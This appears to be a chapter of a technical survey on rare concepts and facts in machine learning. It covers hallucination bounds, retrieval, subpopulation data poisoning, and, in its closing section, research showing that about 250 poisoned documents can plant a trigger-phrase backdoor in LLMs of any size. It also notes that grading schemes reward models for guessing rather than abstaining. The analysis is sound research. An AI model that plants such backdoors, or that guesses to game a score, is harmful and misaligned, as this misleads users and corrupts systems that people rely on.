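Models make some errors on rare concepts because the class name is an uncommon word for the concept. "ATM" appears ten times as often as "cash machine" in LAION, but the ImageNet class is called "cash machine". When Parashar and colleagues replaced each class name with its most common synonym, accuracy improved without further training. The model could evidently recognise some of these concepts but had not connected them with the less common word.

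A second method retrieved the same number of LAION images for each class (for example, 500) and trained a linear classifier on the model's existing representation of them. Combined with the renamed classes, it outperformed the previous best method and took a ten-thousandth of the training time. As with deep feature reweighting on Waterbirds, the representation already contained information that the original classifier did not use well.

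Stronger models do better on rare concepts, though the evidence is getting old. Udandarao and colleagues built the "Let It Wag!" test from the 290 concepts that were rarest across their training sets, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. On this test, 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, even though it has fewer classes to choose from. Among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.58 points on the rare concepts, so the gap was smaller for the more accurate models. In tests by Parashar and colleagues, GPT-4V failed to recognise a night snake and DALL-E 3 failed to draw one. Both systems are several generations behind those of 2026, so these failures are weak evidence about current models.

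### Questions about rarely mentioned facts

For language models, the comparable question is how many relevant documents a model must be trained on before it can answer a factual question. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used trivia questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They ran a program over 2.1 terabytes of training text to identify the people, places and other entities in each document. They counted a document as relevant to the Dante question if it mentioned both Dante and Florence.

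A document can mention both Dante and Florence without saying where Dante was born. The researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something useful, so a count of ten relevant documents means roughly three that state the answer. Counting only mentions of the question's subject, such as Dante, or only mentions of the answer, such as Florence, worked less well, and no longer predicted accuracy among questions with fewer than five relevant documents.

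The largest model in the study was BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters. Its accuracy on the TriviaQA dataset rose from 25% for questions with about ten relevant documents to more than 55% for those with about 10,000, again about ten points for each tenfold increase. Most TriviaQA questions have between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, so the study provides little evidence about facts stated once. It provides no evidence about unseen facts, because the researchers discarded questions with no relevant documents, treating the zero counts as probable errors by the entity-finding program.

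Rare questions could also be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues measured human accuracy on another dataset, Natural Questions. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. However, these people had the background text in front of them, so the result measures how hard the answers are to find in a passage, not how hard they are to remember.

The retraining experiment is more convincing. The researchers chose 100 questions from each frequency range, removed every relevant document from a large web dataset, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on what was left. On questions that originally had many relevant documents, this model did much worse than one trained on the full dataset. Both did badly on questions that had few. Removing the documents cut both the data and the length of training by about 30%. A third model trained without a random 30% of the data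 would have shown how much of the decline came from shorter training.

Larger models answered rare questions more accurately, but the improvement was slow. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. In the paper's main analysis, extending this line to human accuracy gives more than 10^18 parameters, while the introduction mentions 10^15 as an example. Neither number is a useful forecast, because the BLOOM models cover only about a 300-fold range in size, and reaching 10^18 means extending the line by another factor of more than five million, assuming no change in training methods or data.

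A single statement of a fact contains all the information a language model needs, so the gradual rise in accuracy with repetition reflects how models learn and store facts. In experiments by Ramesh and colleagues, private training increased the number of repetitions a model needed. Ordinary training evidently needs repetition too, though the amount depends on the model.

### Facts with no pattern behind them

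Even a model with a perfect memory may have no way to learn a fact that never appears in its training data. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use this to explain some hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They consider arbitrary facts that a model can't infer from other facts, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. In arithmetic, by contrast, a model can learn the rules and apply them to numbers it has never seen.

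In the simplest setting, each training document states at most one fact, every statement is true, and the model generates text without a prompt. The unseen mass is the probability that the next document states a fact missing from the training data. By the Good–Turing estimate, this probability is close to the share of training facts that appear exactly once.

The argument also needs the model to be calibrated. If we group statements by the probability that the model gives them, each group should have the same total probability under the model as in real text. Real text contains new facts at a rate equal to the unseen mass, so a calibrated model has to produce new statements at about that rate. It can't tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of its new statements are false. With at least 99% probability over training sets:

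hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. (The paper's explanation of this formula uses 60 and 6 instead of 300 and 7, but both terms are usually small.) The bound also assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true.

If half of all statements about lunches appear only once in the training data, about half of the lunches a calibrated model describes will be made up. Titles of books and articles usually appear in many places, so the theory does not predict that models will invent references. Yet models were notorious for inventing them, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

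The "share of facts seen once" is a share of mentions. If 800 people's birthdays appear once each and Einstein's appears 3,200 times, the share is 800/4,000, or 20%, even though 800 of the 801 people are singletons. The theorem also doesn't imply that the model gets those 800 birthdays wrong. The model could remember all of them, because the theorem uses their number only to estimate how many other birthdays are missing from the training data. In Feldman's theorem, by contrast, the added error comes from failing to fit the singletons themselves.

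The estimate requires independent documents, so duplicates in web text distort it. Copies of an obituary can turn a singleton into a common fact, and removing duplicates can turn a common fact into a singleton, but neither changes how many facts are missing.

### Prompts and abstentions

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to models that answer users' questions and can reply "I don't know". In the paper's setup, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. Each training example contains a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know".

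The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples N. If every question has at least E wrong answers, the error rate of any trained model satisfies, with at least 99% probability:

error ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, E is 364. With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion training examples and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18.9%. With only a million examples, the third term is much larger and the bound falls to 7.7%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, with a billion examples, a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of almost exactly 20%, which is what we would expect from a model that memorizes every answer it has seen and picks a random date for everyone else.

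The proof turns the language model into a classifier that labels a response valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The language model's error rate is at least twice the classifier's error rate on an equal mix of valid responses and random wrong ones, minus δ and a small correction. If nothing in the training data distinguishes a person's true birthday from the other 364 dates, the classifier will make mistakes, and so will the language model.

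The term δ replaces the earlier measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often responses in real text and responses generated by the model have a model probability above 1/E. If the two rates differ, raising or lowering all the probabilities above 1/E by the same factor would reduce the training loss. A model that can make this adjustment and has reached a minimum of the loss should therefore have a small δ. A small δ is a much weaker condition than full calibration because it concerns only one threshold.

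A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does a database that answers a fixed list of questions and abstains on the rest. The bound allows for this because δ can be large for such systems. But ordinary pretraining teaches a model to abstain about as often as abstentions appear in its training text. People rarely publish a page saying they don't know somebody's birthday, so the training text contains few examples of abstention, even if many birthdays are missing from it.

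Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. Later training can make a model abstain more often but leave it less well calibrated. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

Yet hallucinations continued after this further training, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn none, even a 1-in-365 guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of grading. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A response that has probability p of being correct then has this expected score:

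p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of one point, and 90% means nine. (The paper gives a penalty of two points for 75%, but the formula gives three.)

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives examples of models from early 2025 getting rarely stated facts wrong. DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama all gave wrong titles for his dissertation, without searching the web. These are anecdotes about one person, and newer models may abstain more often.

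### Experiments with controlled frequencies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on datasets where they could control how often each fact appeared. They call a fact seen once a "monofact", a term they borrowed from Kalai and Vempala. Their simplest models were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained these on lists giving an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Such a model can easily make errors, such as attaching the year of one drama to another.

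As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the bound, because miscalibration rose too. When every fact appears once and half of the output is false, the bound implies miscalibration of at least about 50 points. The monofact rate alone can therefore be a poor estimate of how often a model will hallucinate.

They then fine-tuned small T5 and GPT-2 models on synthetic biographies, with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower rates again led to fewer hallucinations. They also deliberately miscalibrated some models by repeating part of the training data. At a monofact rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut the smallest T5 model's hallucination rate by about 40%.

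The method is less promising than this figure suggests. Late repetition made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more, and early repetition reduced their hallucinations by only 8–10%. With repetition, the T5 model's accuracy when asked for a specific fact stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training continued to improve it slowly. The T5 model probably hallucinated less because it generated more of the biographies it had seen repeatedly and fewer new ones. That would help when the model can write about anyone, but not when a user asks about an obscure person.

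Miao and Kearns suggest repeating the monofacts themselves, since a model may remember these poorly. That might well reduce errors on facts seen once, as Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest, but it would not supply any of the missing facts that the theorem is about. These experiments also aren't fully independent of Kalai and Vempala, who developed the theory. Miao and Kearns thank them for discussions, and the paper's two listed reviewers have matching initials and affiliations.

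### Giving up calibration

Calibration may force a model to hallucinate, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that an uncalibrated model avoids hallucinating only if it never generates a statement outside its training data. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it assigns to such statements. When all the training statements are true, every hallucination is one of these new statements.

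The converse holds with high probability if true statements are scarce and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If there are at most K facts and |U| unseen statements, then on average:

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/|U|)

Suppose a model makes statements only about people whose birthdays are missing from its training data. Only one date in 365 is correct for each person, so about 99.7% of its statements will be false on average. This error rate is the same whether the model spreads its guesses over many dates or always chooses the same one, and it does not depend on the model's calibration.

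If we assume that nothing distinguishes true unseen statements from false ones, it follows almost immediately that most new statements are false. But models often say new things that are true, by doing a sum or rewording a known fact. The theory treats statements as strings, so "Florence is Dante's birthplace" could count as an innovation for a model that had only read "Dante was born in Florence". The innovation rate of a real chatbot is therefore not an estimate of its hallucination rate.

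Das and Srivastava also derive a bound that does not weaken as the training set grows, but it divides the unseen mass by K + 1. With a million facts and an unseen mass of 20%, the minimum hallucination rate it guarantees is at most 0.00002%. Their experiment trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of new outputs closely tracked the share that human and machine judges rejected. However, the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, so the experiment measured whether outputs were sensible, not whether they were true.

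Theories with different assumptions reach more optimistic conclusions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that an algorithm given examples from an unknown language can eventually produce new strings from that language without further mistakes, provided the language is on a known, countable list. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) builds on this result. The algorithm relies on structure that the list provides and that arbitrary facts lack by definition.

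### Looking facts up

Retrieval gives a language model relevant documents along with the question, so it can read the answer instead of remembering it. Kandpal and colleagues first tested the ideal case by supplying the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare questions. The models then did better on rare questions than on common ones, just as people had.

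In practice, a search program has to find the passage. Kandpal and colleagues used BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and gave the model the top three passages from Wikipedia. This improved accuracy at every frequency, again most on questions about rare facts. The search was slightly less successful for facts with few relevant documents. These tests used models with at most 20 billion parameters, and both models and search tools have improved greatly since.

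Retrieval can help even if the database contains nothing beyond the training data, because the model needs only one document about a fact, whereas memorising it might have taken hundreds. Retrieval can also help with facts that were missing from the training data, but only if the database contains them. For rare visual concepts, it helps only if a few retrieved pictures are enough to show what the concept looks like.

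When a search finds nothing, a model trained to maximise its score still gains by guessing. Kalai and colleagues add that search may not help with mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word. Search also cannot correct a source that is wrong. A rarely stated fact may have only one source, in which case few true statements would contradict a false one planted by an attacker.

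## Poisoning one subpopulation

When a classifier's training set has few examples of a certain kind, a few wrong labels can outweigh the right ones. This makes rare kinds of examples as vulnerable to false data as rarely stated facts. Jagielski and colleagues introduced the term "subpopulation attack" for data poisoning that exploits this vulnerability, in a paper that appeared as a preprint in 2020 and at a conference in 2021.

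### Between one input and everything

Most earlier research on poisoning had studied two extremes. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular input in advance, such as one photograph of a kiwi, and tries to make the classifier mislabel it. In an availability attack, the attacker tries to lower accuracy on all inputs. A subpopulation attack falls in between. An attack on kiwis should make the classifier fail on kiwi photographs the attacker has never seen, without affecting its accuracy on emus or frogs. A subpopulation attack causes errors on ordinary inputs, whereas a backdoor works only on inputs containing a trigger the attacker has added.

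Let f be the classifier trained on clean data, f′ the classifier trained on poisoned data, and G the attacked group. Two numbers then describe the attack:

target damage = Pr[ f′(x) ≠ y, given x in G ] − Pr[ f(x) ≠ y, given x in G ]

collateral damage = Pr[ f′(x) ≠ y, given x not in G ] − Pr[ f(x) ≠ y, given x not in G ]

Both are increases in error rate, and researchers estimate them on test examples. A successful attack has high target damage and low collateral damage. If G makes up a fraction w of the data, the loss in overall accuracy is:

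w × target damage + (1 − w) × collateral damage

Kiwis make up one image in a thousand, so a target damage of 80 points lowers overall accuracy by only 0.08 points. A collateral damage of 0.1 points would lower it more.

In the experiments of Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker could add examples to the training set but could not see or change the existing ones. The attacker had similar data from the same source and, in most tests, knew what type of network the victim was training.

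### The worst-hit groups

The most striking results come from large image networks. On CIFAR-10, adding 126 wrongly labelled images to 25,000 clean ones raised the error rate on one group by 74 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives this as an error of 74%, but its results list the figure as target damage, which is the increase in error, so the final error rate was probably higher.) On UTKFace, where the networks classified faces by gender, adding 29 images to 7,000 raised the error rate on one group by 50 percentage points.

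The researchers divided each dataset into 100 clusters and attacked one cluster at a time. The table shows the damage to the worst-hit clusters, in percentage points, when the attacker added about as many wrong labels as the cluster had examples. IMDB is a collection of film reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative. The researchers attacked only a sample of its clusters to save computing time.

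| | Worst group | Average of worst five | Average of worst ten | Collateral damage, worst five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.8 | 61.6 | 51.8 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace | 50.0 | 38.5 | 32.9 | 2.9 |
| IMDB | 20.4 | 12.9 | 8.0 | 0.5 |

If the attack had no effect on the other 90 CIFAR-10 clusters, the average over all 100 would be only about 5 points. The real average is probably higher, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

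The worst of many noisy estimates also tends to overstate the damage. A UTKFace group with 29 training images probably has about 25 test images, so a damage of 50 points means about a dozen more misclassified faces. In another test on UTKFace, with groups defined by race and age, accuracy on Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 fell from 100% to 60%. The drop was the same for all three attack sizes, which suggests that the test set had very few such faces, perhaps only five.

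The attacks also look less selective when we count errors instead of comparing rates. The five worst-hit CIFAR-10 groups each make up about 0.7% of the data, roughly 70 of the 10,000 test images. A target damage of 61.6 points adds about 45 errors in such a group, while a collateral damage of 1.3 points adds about 130 outside it. For UTKFace, the attacks add about 13 errors inside the group and 175 outside. Some of the collateral damage may be ordinary variation between training runs. In one test with film reviews it was −0.3 points, so accuracy outside the group rose slightly.

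Averages can be misleading for attacks on single inputs too. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to get each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images of aeroplanes classified as each of the other nine classes. The average success rate was 79%. The attack succeeded in all eight trials for about 59% of the 900 image-class pairs, but in fewer than 40% of trials for 17% of them. They argue that researchers should report results for the hardest targets separately, because an average mixes easy targets with hard ones and a security guarantee has to cover the worst case.

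### Why a majority of labels should be enough

These attacks are simple to analyse if the learner is fully coupled, meaning that it gives every member of a subpopulation the same label. Such a learner minimises its training errors by choosing the most common label in each subpopulation. If the training set has ten kiwis on snow, all labelled "bird", an attacker can change the majority by relabelling six of them "frog" or by adding eleven new ones labelled "frog". The learner will then label any new kiwi on snow "frog".

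No algorithm that works only from the labels can prevent this attack. If a subpopulation has six examples labeled "frog" and four labeled "bird", the labels look the same whether an attacker changed six from "bird" to "frog" or annotators mislabeled four frogs as birds.

Jagielski and colleagues prove a result about the smallest subpopulation. If n training examples fall into k subpopulations, the smallest has at most n/k of them, so about n/k added examples are enough. (An equal number produces only a tie, so the attacker may need one more.) The number is usually much lower if the frequencies are unequal. With 1,000 examples and five subpopulations, n/k is 200. But if the smallest subpopulation has a frequency of 1%, it has ten members on average, and the theorem puts the chance that 20 added examples are enough at more than 99.3%. (The proof uses a non-standard version of a Chernoff bound,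 an inequality for sums of independent events. The standard version gives 96.4%, but the exact probability is about 99.8%, so the conclusion holds here.)

Gupta and colleagues extend the argument to any subpopulation and to an attacker who changes existing labels. If the subpopulation has frequency γ, it has γn training examples on average. They show that flipping 2γn labels is enough except with a probability of at most:

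exp(−9γn/5)

This follows because 2γn flipped labels are a majority unless the subpopulation has at least 4γn members. The attack can therefore fail only if the training set contains at least four times as many members as expected, and a Chernoff bound limits the probability of that. If γn = 10, the attacker flips 20 labels, and the attack fails only if there are 40 or more members instead of 10. The bound on that probability is about e^(−18), or 1.5 in 100 million.

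The failure probability is this small because the attacker can flip twice as many labels as the subpopulation normally has. This usually means flipping all of them, although just over half would be enough.

The theorem also doesn't account for the possibility that the training set has no members whose labels can be flipped. With ten expected members, the chance of this is about 45 in a million, much larger than 1.5 in 100 million. With one expected member, it is 37%. Without any members, the learner has to guess the label even if there is no attack. An attacker who can add examples could then determine the label of the whole subpopulation with a single false example.

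Feldman's argument for memorising singletons also explains why poisoning them does harm. A coupled learner that fits the label on the only kiwi on snow gets the other kiwis on snow right if that label is correct and wrong if it is false.

### Trained networks don't follow the threshold

According to the majority-vote theory, an attack does nothing until the false labels outnumber the true ones, and then the whole group fails. Jagielski and colleagues tested three attack sizes, adding half as many wrong labels as the group had examples, the same number, or twice as many. Damage in the large networks rose much more gradually than the theory predicts:

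| Average damage to the worst five groups | Half as many | The same number | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 |
| UTKFace | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 |
| IMDB | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 |

Even when a group's true labels outnumbered the false ones two to one, the networks lost 24 to 29 points of accuracy on the image datasets. No group fell to 0% accuracy, even with twice as many false labels as true ones.

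Both departures would make sense if the members of a group differ from one another. Some images lie close to a clean network's boundary between two classes, so a few false labels nearby can move them across it. Others resemble clean images outside the group, which continue to support the right label. The clusters may also contain more than one class, so that the correct label of some members was not the majority label even before the poisoning.

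Adding more wrong labels sometimes did less harm. On UCI Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the worst-hit annotated group lost 47 points when the attacker added as many wrongly labeled examples as the group contained, and 25 when the attacker added twice as many. Jagielski and colleagues attribute such reversals to the unpredictable way neural networks train. Because the groups are so small, noise in the test results could also contribute.

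### Small groups and large models

In 1,626 poisoning experiments, Gupta and colleagues found nearly the opposite of what the theory predicts, which is that the rarest groups are the easiest to attack because they have the fewest labels to outnumber. They trained simple networks on Adult, four BERT-family language models on CivilComments, and three image networks on CelebA, where the task was to predict gender. They used annotations to define groups, such as non-toxic comments about Buddhists in CivilComments or young people with dark hair and no beard in CelebA.

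At their main attack strength, they flipped two thirds of a group's labels, so the false labels outnumbered the true ones. A fully coupled learner would get every such group wrong. But the smallest groups lost only 4 points on average on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA. Larger groups lost much more, including one group of 5,541 comments that lost 79 points on average.

For medium-sized groups, the damage depended heavily on the model. The training set has 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists. Flipping two thirds of these labels reduced accuracy on the group by 2 points for BERT Tiny and by 82 points for BERT Medium. The test set has perhaps 150 such comments, so this difference is far too large to be noise. For the largest groups, the models differed by only about 2 points on CivilComments and 1 on CelebA.

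The largest model's average accuracy loss across all groups was greater than the smallest model's on every dataset: 89% greater on Adult, 45% on CivilComments and 22% on CelebA. Gupta and colleagues explain this with a toy example in which the data form clusters in a plane. When they poisoned one cluster, a linear classifier's boundary hardly moved because the surrounding clean clusters held it in place. A network with two layers of 300 units could bend its boundary around the poisoned cluster.

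The results of Jagielski and colleagues suggest that this flexibility matters more than size alone. On UTKFace, they used the same pretrained network twice, once training only its last layer (about 8,000 parameters) and once training all 134 million parameters. With equal numbers of true and false labels, average damage to the worst five groups was 13 points when only the last layer was trained and 38.5 when the whole network was. Feldman and Zhang had found that most memorisation happens before the last layer, so a network that can't change its earlier layers has less opportunity to memorise a false label.

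The finding about small groups is weaker than it looks. Apart from four groups too small to test, the five smallest in CivilComments all consist of toxic comments, while the group of 314 is non-toxic. Toxic comments are the rarer class, so the clean models may already have misclassified many of them. If a model gets only 30% of a group right, an attack can lower its accuracy on that group by at most 30 points. The smallest groups also have only about 15 to 20 test comments each, so 4 points of damage amounts to less than one comment.

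Gupta and colleagues also found that groups of similar relative size were more vulnerable in some datasets than in others. For groups that made up 3% of the training data, they reported damage of up to 80 points on Adult, 35 on CivilComments and 25 on CelebA. They suggest that a network can isolate a group more easily when its defining features are explicit. Adult lists sex and education as inputs, and a few words usually reveal a comment's topic, but a network trained on CelebA has to infer age from pixels. This explanation is plausible, but the 35 points for CivilComments is hard to reconcile with the average damage of 79 points to the group of 5,541 comments, which is about 2% of the same dataset.

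### Share of the group or number of labels

In these experiments, the attacker changed more labels in larger groups. Flipping two thirds of a group's labels meant relabelling about 19 comments in the smallest tested group and almost 21,000, or 8% of the whole training set, in the largest. The results therefore don't show that a small group is safer from an attacker who can plant a given number of false examples. Relabelling can't produce more false labels than the group has members, but an attacker who adds examples doesn't have this limit.

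In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) instead set a fixed level of damage and looked for the smallest number of added examples that made a classifier get at least half of a group wrong. They divided this number by the size of the clean training set to get a difficulty score. They tested linear classifiers against stronger attacks than simple mislabelling, using synthetic data and 2,736 groups from the Adult dataset that the clean classifier did not already get mostly wrong.

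Group size had no strong correlation with difficulty. For a fully coupled learner it should have had a very strong one, since outvoting 300 people takes ten times as many false examples as outvoting 30. The accuracy and loss of the clean classifier on the group did not predict difficulty well either. The best predictor was the difference between two losses, both measured on the clean training data:

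loss of the best available classifier that gets half of the group wrong − loss of the clean classifier

This difference measures the extra errors and lost confidence on clean data that come with failing on the group. For a fully coupled learner, it would come only from the group itself and would therefore grow with the group's size. A linear classifier has to move its whole boundary to misclassify the group, so it may have to misclassify many other examples too. The difference is larger for a group surrounded by confidently classified neighbours than for one at the edge of the data. In one easily separated synthetic dataset, the difficulty of poisoning a group ranged from about 5% to almost 36% of the training set, and it differed by a factor of two between two groups of similar size that were equally far from the boundary.

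Demographic descriptions did not reliably predict how difficult a group was to attack. Women in clerical jobs recorded as "unmarried" had a difficulty of 0.02, or about 310 added examples. Women in clerical jobs recorded as "not in family" had a difficulty of 0.07, or about 1,100 examples, although the two groups were similar in size and the clean classifier classified both without error. Among selected groups of similar size, low earners were easier to attack if more people with the same attributes had high incomes, because those people's labels already moved the classifier toward the prediction the attacker wanted. But difficulty still varied widely among groups that were alike in this respect.

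Xu and colleagues did find that a network's behaviour when trained on clean data predicts its vulnerability, but they studied attacks on single images. Their attacks succeeded 94% of the time on images that networks trained on clean data classified inconsistently during training. On images that those networks consistently got right, the success rate was as low as 47% for some false classes. A network may be able to change its answer for one image without moving its decision boundary elsewhere, which would make the image's distance from the boundary matter more than its neighbours do. Rose and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to more complex models, and that better attacks might need fewer examples than theirs.

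The findings on group size may be compatible, although they seem to conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker needs about 300 false labels regardless of group size. Flipping two thirds of the labels would supply 27 in a group of 40, 209 in a group of 314 and almost 3,700 in a group of 5,541. The attack would hardly affect accuracy on the smallest group but would destroy it on the largest. The group of 314 would be close to the limit, so the attack might fail against a rigid model but succeed against a flexible one, where fewer false labels are needed. This is the pattern in CivilComments. Adding the same number of false examples to groups of different sizes, using the same network each time, would be a good test of this explanation.

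### Does the network recognise the group?

Another explanation for why small annotated groups resist poisoning is that they are weakly coupled. If so, attacks on groups that the network itself distinguishes should do more damage.

Jagielski and colleagues' experiment with clustered CIFAR-10 images provides some evidence for this. Average damage to the worst five clusters was 18.7 points when the clustering used raw pixels, 29.0 when it used the first layer of a small network, and 31.3, 30.5 and 32.7 when it used the second, third and fourth layers. (The paper describes this as a steady rise, despite the small dip at the third layer.) Most of the increase comes from using any learned representation at all, and the deeper layers add little.

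They also report that attacks on clusters are nearly always more effective than attacks on annotated groups. On UTKFace, with twice as many false labels as members, the worst five clusters lost 33.5 points and the worst five annotated groups lost 19.2. At the two smaller attack sizes, there was almost no difference. But there were 100 clusters and only about 20 combinations of race and age, so the five worst clusters would usually look worse than the five worst annotated groups even if both kinds of group were equally vulnerable.

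Their experiment with an existing targeted attack gives a fairer comparison. They ran the same attack on sets of 30 CIFAR-10 images, choosing each set either from a single cluster or at random from a single class. On average, the attack caused errors on 13.4% of the images in a cluster and 7.2% of the random ones. One cluster, where 95% of the images failed, raises the cluster average considerably, but without the most successful attack of each kind the averages would still be about 10% and 6%. Images that are close together in the network's representation are therefore more likely to fail together, as coupling predicts, though most of them did not fail.

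Clusters also depend on the network that produces them. When a different network formed the clusters, average damage to the worst five fell from 61.6 points to 15.7. It stayed at about 16 whether the attacker added half as many false labels as the group had members or twice as many. A majority vote can't explain why the damage barely changed, which suggests that each of these clusters cut across several groups in the network under attack.

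*The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) provides the clearest test of whether a network has to recognise a group, although it studies biased diagnoses rather than attacks. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy and trained networks to detect disease. They repeated this for 11 combinations of dataset and patient attribute, such as sex in chest X-rays or age in photographs of the retina. They also trained networks to predict the group from the image, and used the AUC of these networks to measure how recognisable the group was.

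A small calculation based on their analysis shows why this should matter. Suppose a clean network gives a patient a probability p of having the disease, and the image suggests with probability q that the patient belongs to the mislabelled group. After training on the false labels, the estimate becomes:

p × (1 − 0.25q)

For p = 0.6 and a group that the network can identify with certainty, the result is 0.45, and the network now classifies the patient as healthy. If the network can't distinguish two equally large groups, q is 0.5 and the result is 0.525, so the diagnosis doesn't change. The example shows that false labels can cause errors even when they are a minority.

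The experimental results were consistent with this. There was no significant loss of accuracy in the five combinations where the AUC for identifying the group was below 0.9. Above 0.9, accuracy on the mislabelled group fell more as the group became easier to recognise, and the other group was mostly unharmed. However, all the combinations above 0.9 used chest X-rays and all those below used pictures of skin or eyes, so other differences between the datasets may have contributed.

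The networks trained on false labels also represented more information about the group when the images contained more such information. Networks trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship between the two. False labels can therefore teach a network to distinguish a group that it would not otherwise have needed to distinguish. The mixture model does not account for this because its subpopulations are fixed.

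Even when a subpopulation is easy to recognise, false labels on some of its members may not affect predictions for the rest. The word "Buddhist" makes comments about Buddhists easy to identify, yet BERT Tiny did not extend the false labels to other comments about Buddhists, while BERT Medium did. A network also needs enough examples, or enough flexibility, to learn that the distinction affects the label. For a group with only 40 comments, memorising the false labels one by one might be easier, even for a model that recognises the topic perfectly.

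Attacks on medical groups show what happens when an annotation doesn't match the network's own grouping. Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, relabelled X-rays with signs of pneumonia as normal, in one group of patients at a time. They tested 17 groups defined by sex, age or both, with between 5% and 100% of the positive labels changed. Their vulnerability score measures how quickly the share of missed cases in a group rises relative to the share among all patients. Among the age groups, it ranged from 0.94 for patients aged 40 to 60 to 3.85 for those under 20. (They left out patients over 80 because there were too few.)

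When the attacks targeted women, the scores were 3.91 for women and −3.91 for men. Kulkarni and colleagues include these scores among their evidence that the attacks are highly selective, but the negative score doesn't show that men were unaffected. The score compares each group with the overall rate, so if women do worse than average, men must do better than average, even if the attack harmed them too.

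The attacks also affected similar patients. An attack on male patients under 20 gave them a score of 3.16 and female patients of the same age 2.45. An attack on the female patients gave them a score of −0.18 and the male patients 1.99, so it had more effect on the group the attacker had not chosen. With so few young patients, this could be partly chance. We would also expect it if the network distinguishes children's chests from adults' but makes little distinction between boys and girls. In that case, correct labels for boys would counteract false labels for girls, and an attacker could not reliably harm one group without affecting the other.

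## Poisoning large pretrained models: number of samples against share of the data

Large language models train on billions or trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If an attacker needs to control a fixed share of that text, poisoning gets harder as datasets grow. Earlier experiments usually gave the attacker a share such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens in a dataset of 260 billion. If the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, a larger dataset is no harder to poison, and may even be easier, because developers collect it from more of the web.

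### A few hundred documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size got about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard amount. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice as much text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

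The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. With the standard amount of training text, 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

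These results don't prove that the number is exactly constant. The threshold is between 100 and 250 documents for every dataset, so it could have risen by a factor of up to 2.5 while the data grew 43-fold. It would then grow as about the fourth root of dataset size, far slower than the 43-fold rise a fixed share would require. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution by clean text. The runs with half and twice the text avoid this problem, but they cover only a fourfold range of dataset sizes.

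The pattern also held for a second behaviour, in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model switched from English to German after a trigger. Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

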